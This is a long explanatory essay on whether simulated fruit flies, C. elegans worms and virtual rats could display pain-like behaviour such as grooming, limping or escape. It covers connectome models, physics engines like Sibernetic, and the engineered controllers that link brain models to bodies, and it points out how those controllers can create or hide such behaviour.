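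Bees groom for many reasons unrelated to pain. In *To be on the safe site*, 80 percent of bumblebees groomed their heads after researchers put harmless pine pollen there. The unheated iron is an essential control because it shows how much grooming touch alone causes. It doesn't rule out the possibility that heat might disturb the sense organs on an antenna, and that a bee might clean a malfunctioning antenna just as it cleans a dusty one.

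A second objection is that the grooming could be a reflex. In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords still moved a leg roughly towards a painful spot. Gibbons and colleagues reply that those movements were imprecise and the experiments poorly controlled. They also point out that signals from a bee's antenna go straight to its brain, so the grooming must involve the brain.

The reply shows less than it might seem to, because a pathway through the brain can still be short and automatic. Gibbons and colleagues themselves mention fruit fly research that identified neurons running from the antenna to the brain, and descending neurons that cause antennal grooming when stimulated. An emulated fly might groom a heated antenna through that pathway alone, without anything like a lasting unpleasant state.

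Crickets show a similar response. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, each cricket received a hot touch, a harmless touch and no touch on different occasions, and observers did not know which treatment they were watching. According to Newser, the crickets groomed the heated antenna twice as often as in the other conditions and for about four times as long. The researchers write in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year* that the grooming tapered off over several minutes, and they compare it to a person rubbing a burned hand. Neither the crickets' sex nor how stressful their surroundings were made a difference.

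Taylor (2025), in *Assessing Antennal Grooming as a Flexible Self-Protective Behaviour in Two-Spotted Crickets*, found that crickets groomed for longer after a 70 °C touch, though in this species the effect was stronger in females. When Taylor counted bouts of grooming instead of timing them, males showed no significant effect. The choice between counting and timing would matter just as much for a virtual fly.

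Together these experiments refute the claim that insects never tend an injured part. Gibbons and colleagues conclude from their result that bees, wasps and ants now meet five of eight criteria for pain, though they accept that no behaviour can prove that a bee feels anything. The experiments used bees and crickets, but the connectomes and virtual bodies for brain emulation are those of fruit flies. Someone would need to run the same experiment on live fruit flies before anyone could say whether an emulated fly had groomed its antenna as a live one would.

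A modeller could easily set up a virtual version by activating the heat-sensing neurons of one antenna in some runs and only its touch-sensing neurons in others, then measuring how long the forelegs spent on each antenna. Muñoz Arias's results suggest that the modeller should keep other activity in the network the same between runs. Touching one antenna made the standing male fly back away in 27 of 32 runs, but when he was also given a strong command to walk forwards, he only slowed down. The female fly neither backed away nor slowed down.

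### Walking with a missing leg

Flies that lose a leg often walk differently, and much of the change is mechanical. If a fly loses its left middle leg, one of its two tripods has only two feet, so the fly has to adjust on every other step even if it feels nothing. *Leg amputation modifies coordinated activation of the middle leg muscles* notes that losing a leg shifts a cricket's balance and alters its walking, and reports changes in the muscle activity of the middle legs.

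Losing a leg also removes the sensors in it. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* cites evidence that amputation disturbs coordination between the legs of slowly walking flies because signals about the missing leg's position no longer arrive. *Quantification of gait parameters* reports a similar effect in uninjured flies. Researchers used genetic methods to block position signals from intact legs and filmed the flies' glowing footprints, much as CatWalk does for rats. The flies' steps changed and became less precise, especially at low speed.

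Smaller injuries may have little effect. In *The Effect of Stress on Motor Function in Drosophila*, researchers cut off the tip of one front foot in 17 flies to make it slip. The leg's backward movement during walking did not differ significantly between just after the cut and the end of the recovery period. The researchers also covered the claws of intact feet with superglue, which reduces grip without making a wound. Comparing cut feet with glued ones is a good way to separate the effects of injury from those of slipping.

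A simulated fly could change its gait for the same reasons without any nociceptors. One of Wang-Chen and colleagues' walking controllers times each leg's steps partly by what the neighbouring legs are doing. If a modeller deleted a leg and its signals, the neighbouring legs would probably step at different times. The controller would be applying its usual rules to fewer legs, though the fly might appear to be adapting to an injury.

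Actuators can produce misleading differences too. Because neither connectome could coordinate the six legs to walk, Muñoz Arias used an engineered walking controller that took commands from the connectome. The fly with the female connectome walked at 11.1 millimetres per second with a simple torque actuator, but at 4.6 with a pair of Hill-type muscles at each joint. Without the engineered controller, neither connectome could hold the body up, and the fly rested at about the same height as a limp one. An observer who didn't know how the simulation worked might think that the slower fly or the one that couldn't stand was hurt.

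A modeller can look for a change that depends on injury signals by leaving the leg in place and varying only the activity of the neurons that respond to damage. If the simulated fly then put less weight on that leg, the change could not be due to the support or feedback lost when a leg is removed. Live flies, however, might not take weight off an injured leg at all.

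## The simulated worm, a body without limbs or face

*C. elegans* has no legs to limp on and no face to grimace with, so an observer can judge it only by how its whole body bends and moves. Its simulated bodies are also soft, unlike those of the simulated rats and flies, which are jointed. OpenWorm builds its worm from particles in a physics engine called Sibernetic.

### A body made of particles

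*DD001* (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026), one of OpenWorm's numbered design documents, describes a scene of about 100,000 particles. Some 50,000 are liquid, 40,000 form the elastic body wall, and 10,000 mark surfaces such as the ground. OpenWorm's status page, *NeuroMechanical Modeling*, gives 30,000 elastic particles and 20,000 for the ground. The two also differ on whether the liquid represents the fluid inside the worm or around it.

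Springs link neighbouring elastic particles. A spring with stiffness *k*, length *r* and rest length *L*₀ pulls with a force *k*(*r* − *L*₀). OpenWorm abandoned an early version that had springs but no fluid, because a worm has no skeleton and its muscles need the pressure of its internal fluid to pull against.

Sibernetic calculates this pressure with smoothed particle hydrodynamics, a method that works out the properties of a fluid at each particle from the particles nearby. The density at particle *i* is

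*ρᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ W(rᵢⱼ, h)*

Here *mⱼ* is the mass of particle *j* and *rᵢⱼ* is its distance from particle *i*. The weight *W* shrinks with distance and reaches zero at the smoothing radius *h*. Sibernetic makes *W* proportional to (*h*² − *r*²)³, so a particle at half the smoothing radius has 42 percent of the weight it would have at zero distance, and a particle at nine tenths of the radius has less than 1 percent.

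When muscles squeeze the worm, its particles crowd together and the calculated density rises. The engine then raises the pressure to push the particles apart, and repeats this correction about three to seven times in each step. A step covers 20 microseconds of simulated time, a hundredth of the step length in the human simulation MS-Emulator.

The simulated worm's body can shorten, bulge and bend anywhere along its length, but it can't be wounded. Its wall is a uniform elastic material, and Palyanov and Khayrulin would consider a different method if they needed to model a torn cuticle (the worm's outer layer). The engine doesn't model temperature, so a modeller would have to simulate a cut or a burn through the neurons, as with the fly.

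### From calcium to force

A real worm has 95 body-wall muscles in four rows that run from head to tail. The simulated worm in Sibernetic has 96, with 24 in each row. The body bends when the muscles on one side shorten while those on the other relax.

OpenWorm's *DD003* (2026) sets out how a neuron's signal becomes a pull. The signal raises the voltage of a muscle cell, which opens calcium channels. The calcium concentration then changes at the rate

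*d*[Ca]/*dt* = −*βI* − [Ca]/*τ*

*I* is the calcium current, which is negative when calcium flows into the cell, and *β* converts current into concentration. The time constant *τ* is 11.6 milliseconds. The muscle's activation *a* and force *F* are

*a* = min(1, [Ca]/[Ca]ₘₐₓ)  and  *F* = *aF*ₘₐₓ

Once the calcium current stops, the activation of a partly active muscle halves every 8 milliseconds. The muscle stops pulling almost at once, so the worm can hold a bend only while its neurons keep driving the muscles.

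Palyanov and Khayrulin give a different formula for the last step, in which activation makes a muscle's springs stiffer instead of adding a force. A spring at its rest length exerts no force however stiff it is, so this version works only if the body's internal pressure already keeps the springs stretched. Sibernetic can also make springs contract on command, as *From decision to action* describes for a simulated frog tadpole. Comparing muscle forces between two versions of the worm therefore requires knowing which rule each one uses.

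OpenWorm's muscles are much simpler than Hill-type muscles because their force depends only on calcium. The project justifies this simplification by citing *Caenorhabditis elegans body wall muscles are simple actuators* (Boyle and Cohen, 2008). The paper's electrical model suggested that the muscles have no obvious role in generating the crawling rhythm, which would then have to come from neurons.

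### Crawling, swimming and the 15 percent target

*Three-dimensional simulation of the Caenorhabditis elegans body and muscle cells* (Palyanov, Khayrulin and Larson, 2018) describes how different patterns of muscle activation made the Sibernetic worm crawl on a gel and swim in a liquid. The gel was a grid of small elastic cubes, and the liquid consisted of particles. The table compares the results with measurements from live worms.

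| Measure | Crawling, simulated | Crawling, live | Swimming, simulated | Swimming, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mm per second) | 0.13–0.15 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.26–0.41 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| Bending cycles per second | 0.36–0.37 | 0.3–0.8 | 1.76–1.83 | 1.74 ± 0.16 |
| Wavelength (mm) | 0.62–0.72 | 0.65 | 0.43–0.47 | 0.46 |

The simulated worm's movements mostly match those of live worms, although its fastest swimming is about 40 percent faster than the live average. Palyanov and Khayrulin say the body has also reproduced sharp turns and body shortening, but they give measurements only for crawling and swimming. Because people chose the muscle patterns, the results show which movements the body can make, but not which ones a worm's neurons would produce.

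OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026) requires the whole simulation to produce a speed, wavelength, frequency, amplitude and gait within 15 percent of the values in recordings that William Schafer's laboratory published in 2013. All five describe ordinary movement, so a simulated worm could meet the standard without reacting to a hot needle.

The project's documents are inconsistent about whether the simulation already meets this target. OpenWorm's February roadmap (2026) reports that movement matches the recordings in 15-millisecond runs with neurons and body connected. A worm that bends 0.37 times per second takes 2.7 seconds to complete one cycle, so a 15-millisecond run covers less than 1 percent of a cycle, and the worm would move about 2 micrometres. Any real agreement must therefore come from longer runs. The same roadmap calls the software for comparing movements "broken", and DD010 lists nearly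 all the validation scripts as still to be written.

The neurons contribute less to the crawling than a video might suggest. The current simulation gives all 302 the same electrical properties, so a nociceptor differs from a motor neuron only in its connections. In *OpenWorm*, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) set the neurons' activity by hand and passed the resulting muscle signals to the body. In *c302*, Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) used a network of simulated neurons to produce five seconds of muscle activity suitable for forward crawling, but they fed an assumed rhythm into two of the motor neurons.

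### The planned sense of touch

In OpenWorm's simulation, signals still travel only from the neurons to the body. OpenWorm's *DD019* (2026) proposes adding signals from the body to the neurons, a feature the roadmap scheduled for December 2026. Sibernetic would measure how much the body wall deforms near each touch neuron, and the deformation would open ion channels in that neuron. A tap near the head should then activate AVA, a neuron that triggers backward crawling.

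To pass, the worm must reverse within a second, travel back at least one body length and crawl forwards again within ten seconds of the tap. A touch near the tail should make it speed up instead. OpenWorm's existing network of neurons for this reflex "does not produce the correct behavior", according to a note in its code.

The draft code for measuring deformation has a flaw that would matter for any test of pain behaviour. It compares each particle's position with its starting position but doesn't subtract the worm's own travel. The touch channels are half open at a deformation of 0.05, which in this code corresponds to a shift of about 1.5 micrometres. A worm crawling at 0.15 millimetres per second would move that far in about 10 milliseconds, so the channels would half open even if nothing had touched the worm.

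The channels also switch off if the deformation continues, with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. After a few seconds of crawling, the worm would probably be numb, so its failure to react to a tap would not be evidence about its nervous system. Measuring how far the springs have stretched, instead of how far the particles have moved, would avoid the problem.

The plan is also weak on harsh touch, which a live worm detects partly with a pair of branching neurons called PVD. It gives PVD the same channels as the neurons for gentle touch, so both would respond to the same deformation. PVD would cover more of the body and connect to different neurons, but a gentle tap could set it off, so a modeller could not assume from its response that the stimulus was strong enough to harm a live worm.

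### Models that already close the loop

BAAIWorm, the 2024 model that steers towards a simulated chemical, has a simpler body than Sibernetic's. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes the body as a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra. The model calculates thrust and drag on the worm's surface instead of simulating the surrounding fluid. Palyanov and Khayrulin note that this makes the body fast enough to run in real time but leaves out the pressure inside it.

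The feedback in BAAIWorm comes from a food gradient. Ma's team also found that altering the simulated synapses changed how the worm moved, but a one-way simulation can run this kind of test too. *The embodied brain*, a 2026 review, still describes the model's achievement as movement towards attractors. Moving towards food is not evidence that the worm could escape from harm, because escape uses different sensory neurons and often a different crawling direction.

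*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* (Kim, 2025) comes closer with modWorm, a model that combines the complete connectome with simulated muscles, a body and feedback from the body's posture. Stimulating suitable neurons makes the simulated worm crawl forwards or backwards, and well-timed extra stimuli make it turn or perform an avoidance movement. An extension, mod-SenseWorm, converts the oxygen level around the worm into neural stimulation. When oxygen rises, the simulated worm avoids it, as live worms do.

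*Dynamic Worm* (Kim and Shlizerman, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the simulation, reports that the worm crawled and turned coherently only when the modellers stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons). If a modeller has to activate the interneurons as well as the sensory neurons, part of the response comes from the modeller. It would be a stronger result if the worm reversed after stimulation of its nociceptors alone.

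One recent model is still narrow in scope. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* uses a simplified connectome to study forward crawling, so an observer can learn little from it about escape.

### What a live worm does when something harms it

When a worm senses a harmful chemical or a touch at its head, it usually stops and crawls backwards. After a tap, the reversal begins within about 300 to 800 milliseconds. A long reversal often ends in an omega turn, in which the worm bends into the shape of the Greek letter Ω, with its head almost touching its tail. It then crawls away in a new direction. Harm near the tail makes the worm speed up instead of reversing.

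Some responses outlast the stimulus. In 2023, Ling Fei Tee, Koutarou Kimura and colleagues gave worms an electric shock for five seconds. The worms moved two to three times faster and stayed fast for more than a minute after the shock ended. Avoidance can last even longer. Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann reported in 2005 that worms exposed to disease-causing bacteria for several hours learned to avoid the smell of those bacteria.

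The simulated bodies should be capable of most of these movements. A worm reverses by sending its bending wave from tail to head instead of from head to tail, and nothing in Sibernetic's four rows of muscles prevents that.

An omega turn requires a sharper bend. If a worm 1 millimetre long and 0.08 millimetres wide bent into a full circle, the radius of its midline would be 0.16 millimetres. The inner wall would be about 25 percent shorter than the midline and the outer wall 25 percent longer. A soft body, such as the one Sibernetic simulates, can deform this much.

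ElegansBot, a two-dimensional chain of rigid segments, has reproduced the sequence of crawling forwards, reversing, making an omega turn and crawling forwards again. According to *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns*, its inputs include body shapes recorded from live worms. A reviewer whose comments were published with the paper wrote that realistic movement was therefore not very surprising. The model calculates how friction turns those shapes into movement, but does not explain why a worm would choose to make them.

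To crawl faster, the simulated worm needs a faster bending wave. In Sibernetic, the wave has a wavelength of 0.67 millimetres and a frequency of 0.37 cycles per second, so it travels along the body at about 0.25 millimetres per second, while the worm advances at about 0.14. If the worm still slips by the same proportion, doubling the frequency to 0.74 cycles per second doubles its speed. That frequency is within the range for live crawling. Tripling the speed would take 1.1 cycles per second, and an engineer would have to check whether the muscles are strong enough to bend the body that fast in gel.

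| Response | Can a simulated body perform it? | What has produced it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Yes | Chosen stimulation of neurons in modWorm; recorded shapes in ElegansBot |
| Sharp turn | Yes | Chosen muscle patterns in Sibernetic; timed stimulation of neurons in modWorm; recorded shapes in ElegansBot |
| Speeding up after harm | Probably | Nothing yet; OpenWorm plans it for touches near the tail |
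| Lasting avoidance | Yes, since it needs only crawling and turning | Nothing yet; mod-SenseWorm responds to current oxygen levels, not to a memory |

The worm's body can express lasting avoidance more easily than the other three behaviours, but its nervous system has the most difficulty producing it, because fixed synapses hinder learning as much as they do in the fly.

### Why "writhing" is the wrong word

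A worm has no legs or face, so it can't limp or grimace. Whether it could guard an injury is slightly less clear, because it could in principle bend less around the injured part. But a worm moves forwards by passing a bending wave along its body, so it can't rest one part and move with the others. If one stretch of the worm stayed straight, damaged muscle would be a simpler explanation than guarding.

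Writhing would be a misleading measure of pain in a worm, though the word seems more natural here. *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns* notes that *C. elegans* bends in a wave whenever it crawls forwards or backwards. If an observer counted each full bending cycle as a writhe, then at the frequencies Sibernetic produces, moving a healthy worm from gel to liquid would multiply its "pain score" by about five, from about 220 in ten minutes of crawling to about 1,080 in ten minutes of swimming.

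Healthy mice seldom make the abdominal contractions of writhing, so the contractions are easy to notice. The nearest equivalent in a worm is a change from its own pre-stimulus rate of reversals or sharp bends called omega turns. Worms also make both movements while searching for food, so an observer needs an unharmed control as well.

### A reflex, or a state that hunger can change

These responses can be read as reflexes. Worms normally ignore capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers hot. In 2002, David Tobin, Cornelia Bargmann and colleagues added the mammalian capsaicin receptor to ASH, a pair of nociceptors in the worm's head, and the worms then avoided capsaicin.

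Activity in a few sensory neurons was apparently enough to start the escape, whatever caused that activity, since the capsaicin had not become harmful to the worms in any new way. A reflex works like this, and an emulation could reproduce it with a short path from ASH to the neurons that trigger reversal. But the experiment doesn't rule out a longer-lasting state, because capsaicin also hurts people by activating their nociceptors.

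The other interpretation is that harm puts the worm into a state that competes with its other needs. In 2016, Dipon Ghosh, Michael Nitabach and colleagues surrounded worms with a ring of very concentrated solution that could dry them out, and placed a food odour outside it. Hungry worms were more likely to cross than well-fed ones, whereas a fixed reflex would have turned both back equally often.

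Ghosh and colleagues traced part of the effect to an interneuron that makes ASH more sensitive by releasing a chemical called tyramine. Hunger suppresses this signal. A sceptic can reasonably call the result a reflex with an adjustable threshold, since a change in the first neuron's sensitivity could be enough to explain it. The electric-shock experiment is harder to describe that way because the worms kept moving fast long after the shock ended, but that persistence alone doesn't establish that they felt anything either.

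OpenWorm's current simulation could reproduce at most the reflex, because it includes neither hunger nor slow chemical signals. The roadmap would add 31,479 neuropeptide-receptor interactions, but tyramine is not a neuropeptide, and OpenWorm lists it under a later egg-laying circuit. A simulated worm without tyramine might cross the ring more readily than a well-fed live worm, and an observer could mistake the effect of the missing signal for weaker aversion.

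## How the emulated brain is connected to the body

The virtual rat has the joints to limp and the virtual fly has the joints to withdraw a leg, but neither will do so unless a command reaches those joints. In most existing systems, engineered software replaces some of the neurons that would carry this command in a live animal. The software can block a pain behaviour that the brain model commanded, or produce one that the brain model did not cause.

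### From the brain to the muscles

In a mammal, the brain sends commands to the spinal cord, where local circuits convert them into activity in motor neurons, the cells that make muscles contract. In flies, descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the motor neurons in the ventral nerve cord. The female fly connectome that Muñoz Arias used has about 156,000 neurons, of which 805 are motor neurons.

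Signals about harm travel from the body to the brain. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (Jones, Sustar and colleagues, 2025) describes about 30 nociceptors that cover the adult fly's abdomen and respond to a probe at 40 °C. Their fibres enter the nerve cord, where about half of their synapses are onto ascending neurons that lead to the brain. When the researchers activated these nociceptors with light, flies sped up after about 100 milliseconds on average and often jumped after about 480 milliseconds. Headless flies kicked their legs and groomed their abdomens but never walked in a coordinated way.

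The nerve cord can produce some responses to harm on its own, but running away requires the brain. A model of only the brain leaves out the abdominal nociceptors, the circuits for kicking and the leg motor neurons. A modeller could still stimulate the ascending neurons where they end in the brain, because the brain connectome includes those endings. But the modeller would have to engineer a connection to carry any resulting command to the legs.

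### How a link can hide or invent a behaviour

Most engineered links have two stages:

*z = R(x)*

*u = C(z, s)*

Here *x* is the activity of all the emulated neurons. The readout *R* samples some of them and reduces their activity to a short list of numbers, *z*. The controller *C* combines *z* with the body's current state *s* to produce the actuator commands *u*.

If an injury changes the brain activity *x* but not the readout signal *z*, the body moves exactly as it did before. This could happen even if the injury affected thousands of neurons, as long as the readout *R* sampled none of them. If *z* does change, the body can still make only the movements that the controller *C* can produce. The body might also limp when *x* is random noise, if engineers trained *C* on lame animals. Someone watching the body couldn't distinguish these cases, but a modeller could find where the behaviour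 began or disappeared by recording *x*, *z* and the controller's output *u* separately.

### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and the body is NeuroMechFly. The software runs the brain and the body in alternating 15-millisecond steps. Virtual sugar and dust activate the matching sensory neurons. A separate model of the fly's visual system also feeds into the brain, but the company calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

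Eon reads the activity of a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, plus a motor neuron for feeding, and uses it to steer ready-made controllers, so the brain model doesn't control the legs joint by joint. The table lists the behaviours that Eon describes and how a signal of harm might affect each one if it reached the right neurons.

| Behaviour | Neurons that Eon reads | Does the body perform it? | Possible effect of harm |
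|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 | Yes | The fly turns away |
| Walking forwards | oDN1 | Yes | The fly speeds up or stops |
| Grooming the antennae | Antennal descending neurons | Yes | The fly grooms, as it does for dust |
| Feeding | MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis | Yes | The fly stops eating |
| Walking backwards | Not named | Not in the demonstration | The fly backs away |
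| Escaping | Giant fibre | Not yet | The fly jumps |

None of these channels is specific to injury, and Eon doesn't mention nociceptors among the inputs. The input closest to an unpleasant stimulus is bitter taste. No channel lets the brain lift or keep weight off a particular leg, so this fly can't guard an injured one.

A live fly turns partly by shortening the strides of the legs on the side it is turning towards. If a virtual fly turned the same way, an observer might mistake the turn for guarding and think the fly was sparing those legs.

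Escape is the clearest example of a command that the virtual body cannot carry out. One group of ascending neurons that Jones and colleagues identified connects strongly to the giant fibres, which trigger a rapid take-off. Stimulating those ascending neurons in Eon's brain model might make the giant fibres fire. But Eon Systems has "not yet implemented escape behavior in the body", so the virtual fly could keep walking towards its food.

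Eon acknowledges that it chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, that 15-millisecond steps may be too slow for some behaviours, and that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It also says that its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, gave another reason for the shortcut in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*: "We can't trace the actual motor neurons because the body was not scanned."

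Andregg had nevertheless announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly", and neuroscientists objected. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulation leaves out about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord. It argues that the connectome could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

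A hobbyist's attempt to rebuild the fly gives a further but weak reason for doubt. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, the hobbyist describes hoping that the taste of sugar had made the fly walk, then realising that constant artificial stimulation of a walking neuron called P9 was driving it forward. Eon names a different neuron, oDN1, in its own account, so the two versions may differ.

### Adding the nerve cord

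Two later simulations include the nerve cord, which removes some of the shortcuts. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from the female fly connectome without training them. Before connecting the network to a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in live flies is known. Seven passed, including the one from neurons that detect an approaching object to the giant fibre.

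The giant fibre's signal then failed to reach the motor neuron for jumping. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, 0.5 percent of the motor neuron's input. In a live fly, electrical connections carry much of the signal, but the connectome doesn't record them. When Minnick and colleagues added an artificial connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired once for every giant fibre spike. Muñoz Arias added a similar connection to both the male and female networks, and the motor neuron fired 0.2 milliseconds after each spike, compared with about 0.3 in live flies.

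Without that addition, a fly with a complete connectome and strong legs would stay on the ground when its giant fibres fired. A response to injury could fail in the same way if it depended on a connection missing from the data. Minnick and colleagues found that pathways generally carried a signal if they supplied at least 2 percent of the target neuron's input. A modeller could use this threshold as a rough check on the path from the abdominal nociceptors to the legs, although none of the 15 pathways tested began with a nociceptor.

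The rule that links motor neurons to the body can also change what a command does. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, the firing rate of each leg's motor neurons sets how strongly that leg steps, but the leg can only step forwards. Stimulating the neurons for backward walking still activates some leg motor neurons, so a virtual fly commanded to back away from a hot surface might appear to walk onto it. Steering is also reversed, because stronger activity on one side turns the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a live fly turns towards it.

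The strength of each movement also depends on the actuator's gain, meaning how much force it produces for a given command. Modellers often have to guess this value, according to *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026). In Muñoz Arias's simplest actuator, each spike raises the activation *a* by 0.4(1 − *a*), and the activation then decays with a time constant of 12 milliseconds. A motor neuron firing steadily 10 times per second produces an average activation of about 5 percent, and one firing 100 times per second produces about 37 percent. Replacing 0.4 with 0.2 would roughly halve the activation at the lower rate. A weak command to lift a leg could then produce a visible movement in one simulation but not in the other, even with identical activity in the nervous system.

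The connectome in Muñoz Arias's fly cannot make the body limp. The fly needs the engineered walking controller to stand and walk, and while that controller is running, the leg motor neurons have no effect on the legs. The connectome can only send the controller commands to go forwards, turn or go backwards, and none of these takes weight off one leg.

### Behaviour that comes from a rule

In its virtual body, Minnick and colleagues' emulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. After they shuffled the connections between its neurons, it reached 18 percent. This seemed to show that finding the odour depended on the fly's real wiring.

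Muñoz Arias rebuilt the simulation from its description and reached a different conclusion. A hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger, which turned the fly towards the source. The network contributed only one number, which set how strongly the rule acted. The table gives the average number of sources that the rebuilt fly reached, out of 32. In the "damaged" network, Muñoz Arias disabled the part of the brain that computes this number.

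| Version of the rule | Intact network | Shuffled network | Damaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network sets the number | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Muñoz Arias fixes the number at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the number fixed, the shuffled and damaged networks did about as well as the intact one. When Muñoz Arias switched off the odour rule, the intact fly found only 1.9 sources on average, no more than a fly wandering at random. The rebuild never matched the original's 95 percent, so it may differ in ways that matter, but its results are good evidence that the odour rule produced the navigation.

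An engineer could produce a misleading limp in the same way, by writing a rule that shortens the left middle leg's steps whenever certain neurons respond to an injury. The rule would create the limp, and the connectome would only set its size. Shuffling the connectome would probably still weaken the neurons' response and reduce the limp, which would make the limp seem to come from the fly's wiring. Holding the neurons' response constant, as Muñoz Arias did with the odour number, would reveal that the rule creates it.

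### A virtual rat that copies real ones

An artificial neural network, not an emulated brain, controls the virtual rodent. Aldarondo and colleagues used imitation learning to train the network to make the body copy live rats. They recorded 607 hours of freely moving rats with six cameras and fitted the virtual skeleton to the recordings. For training, they chose 847 five-second clips of varied behaviour, about 71 minutes in total.

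At each step, the network receives the current state of the virtual body and the movements that the real rat made over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds. It outputs the joint torques needed to make the virtual body follow those movements. Training rewarded the network for matching the real rat. Engineers call this an inverse dynamics model because it works backwards from a desired movement to the forces that would cause it.

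If the real rat limped, the virtual one would probably limp too, because the network would receive a series of target poses with the sore paw raised and calculate the torques to match. The network might not need lame rats in its training data, since it could copy many movements it had not seen before. Aldarondo and colleagues did not test this with injured animals.

The virtual rat would limp because the real rat limped. If a painkiller made the real rat walk normally, the virtual rat would walk normally too, without any change to the simulation. The network has no input for tissue damage, so injuring the virtual paw would have no effect unless the damage changed how the body moved.

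Some guarding might also be lost when the virtual rat copies a real rat's movements. A camera records where a paw is, but not how hard it presses on the floor. If a standing rat kept its sore paw in place but took most of the weight off it, its tracked posture could look almost normal. The virtual rat would copy that posture and might still put its full weight on the paw.

### Why a match with brain recordings isn't an emulation

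Aldarondo and colleagues also recorded neurons in the rats while they moved, 843 in the motor cortex and 1,249 in part of the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. The artificial network's activity was a better predictor of when those neurons fired than the rat's joint angles, its speed of movement or the estimated forces on its body. Behaviours that produced similar patterns of activity in the brain also tended to do so in the network.

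Both the network and the rat have to calculate which forces will produce a movement, so the similarity between the network's activity and the rat's neural activity suggests that the motor cortex and striatum help with that calculation. But it doesn't mean that the network contains a copy of either region. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each neuron's activity from the network's, so no artificial unit has to correspond to a particular cell.

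The strongest evidence against calling the network an emulation is that networks trained with several different internal designs all gave broadly similar results. If different designs can predict the activity of the same neurons, a good prediction can't show that one of them has the rat's wiring. The recordings also came from healthy rats and from two brain regions involved in movement, so they don't test whether the network has anything like the brain's response to injury.

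### What a reusable controller leaves out

Zhang and colleagues' MIMIC-MJX is the successor to the system that trained the virtual rodent. It runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor and works with rat, fly, worm, stick insect and mouse-arm bodies. The "emulation" in its subtitle refers to reproducing movements, not nervous systems. The first 50 clips, just over four minutes of rat behaviour, produced most of the improvement in copying new movements. A similar amount of footage of lame rats might be enough to teach a virtual rat to limp.

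MIMIC-MJX can also split a trained network in two and reuse the part that moves the body. This part takes a list of numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call a "motor intention", and converts it into joint torques. A new network can then learn a task by sending motor intentions to this part, without learning how to walk. Someone could connect an emulated rat brain to a virtual body by translating the brain's activity into motor intentions.

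However, the reused controller favours the movements in its training data. Zhang and colleagues set a virtual rat the task of running at different speeds. With the reused controller, it could not exceed about 0.6 metres per second, near the upper end of the speeds in the training data. A network that learned from scratch reached 2.0 metres per second in the same body, though with a jittery, unnatural gait.

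The same kind of limit might apply to limping. If the training data came only from healthy rats, the controller could turn a command to spare one paw into an ordinary step. Zhang and colleagues loosened the restriction by adding noise during training to the feedback the controller received about the body, which allowed higher speeds but made the gait less natural. A controller trained this way might therefore allow a limp, but it could also make a healthy virtual rat move oddly enough to look injured.

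Wei and colleagues' simulated walkers showed that even a perfect copy of a movement doesn't reveal the commands behind it. Zhang and colleagues suggest also recording muscle activity or the forces under the feet. The foot forces would be especially useful for limping because they would show how much weight the rat kept off its sore paw.

### The worm that walks like a fly

The digital sphinx, which combines a worm's connectome with a fly's body, is an extreme case of the problem of trained links. It feeds random mixtures of 148 measurements of the fly's legs and body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without distinguishing between neurons for touch, smell or body position. The signals pass through the 302-neuron network to the worm's motor neurons. A trained artificial network, the decoder, then compresses the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers and converts those into 42 torque commands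 for the fly's legs.

The researchers used MIMIC-MJX to train the decoder to imitate recordings of real flies, and left the worm's synapses unchanged. The worm's neurons were rhythmically active as the chimera walked, but only because its stepping legs sent them rhythmic signals. Because worms have no legs, the activity of any particular neuron had no meaning.

The group concludes that accurate models of a brain and a body are not enough if the link between them is unrealistic. The worm's network supplied varied signals, and the decoder learned which combinations were useful for walking. A randomly connected network could probably have done the same. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that other researchers should use such a network as a control.

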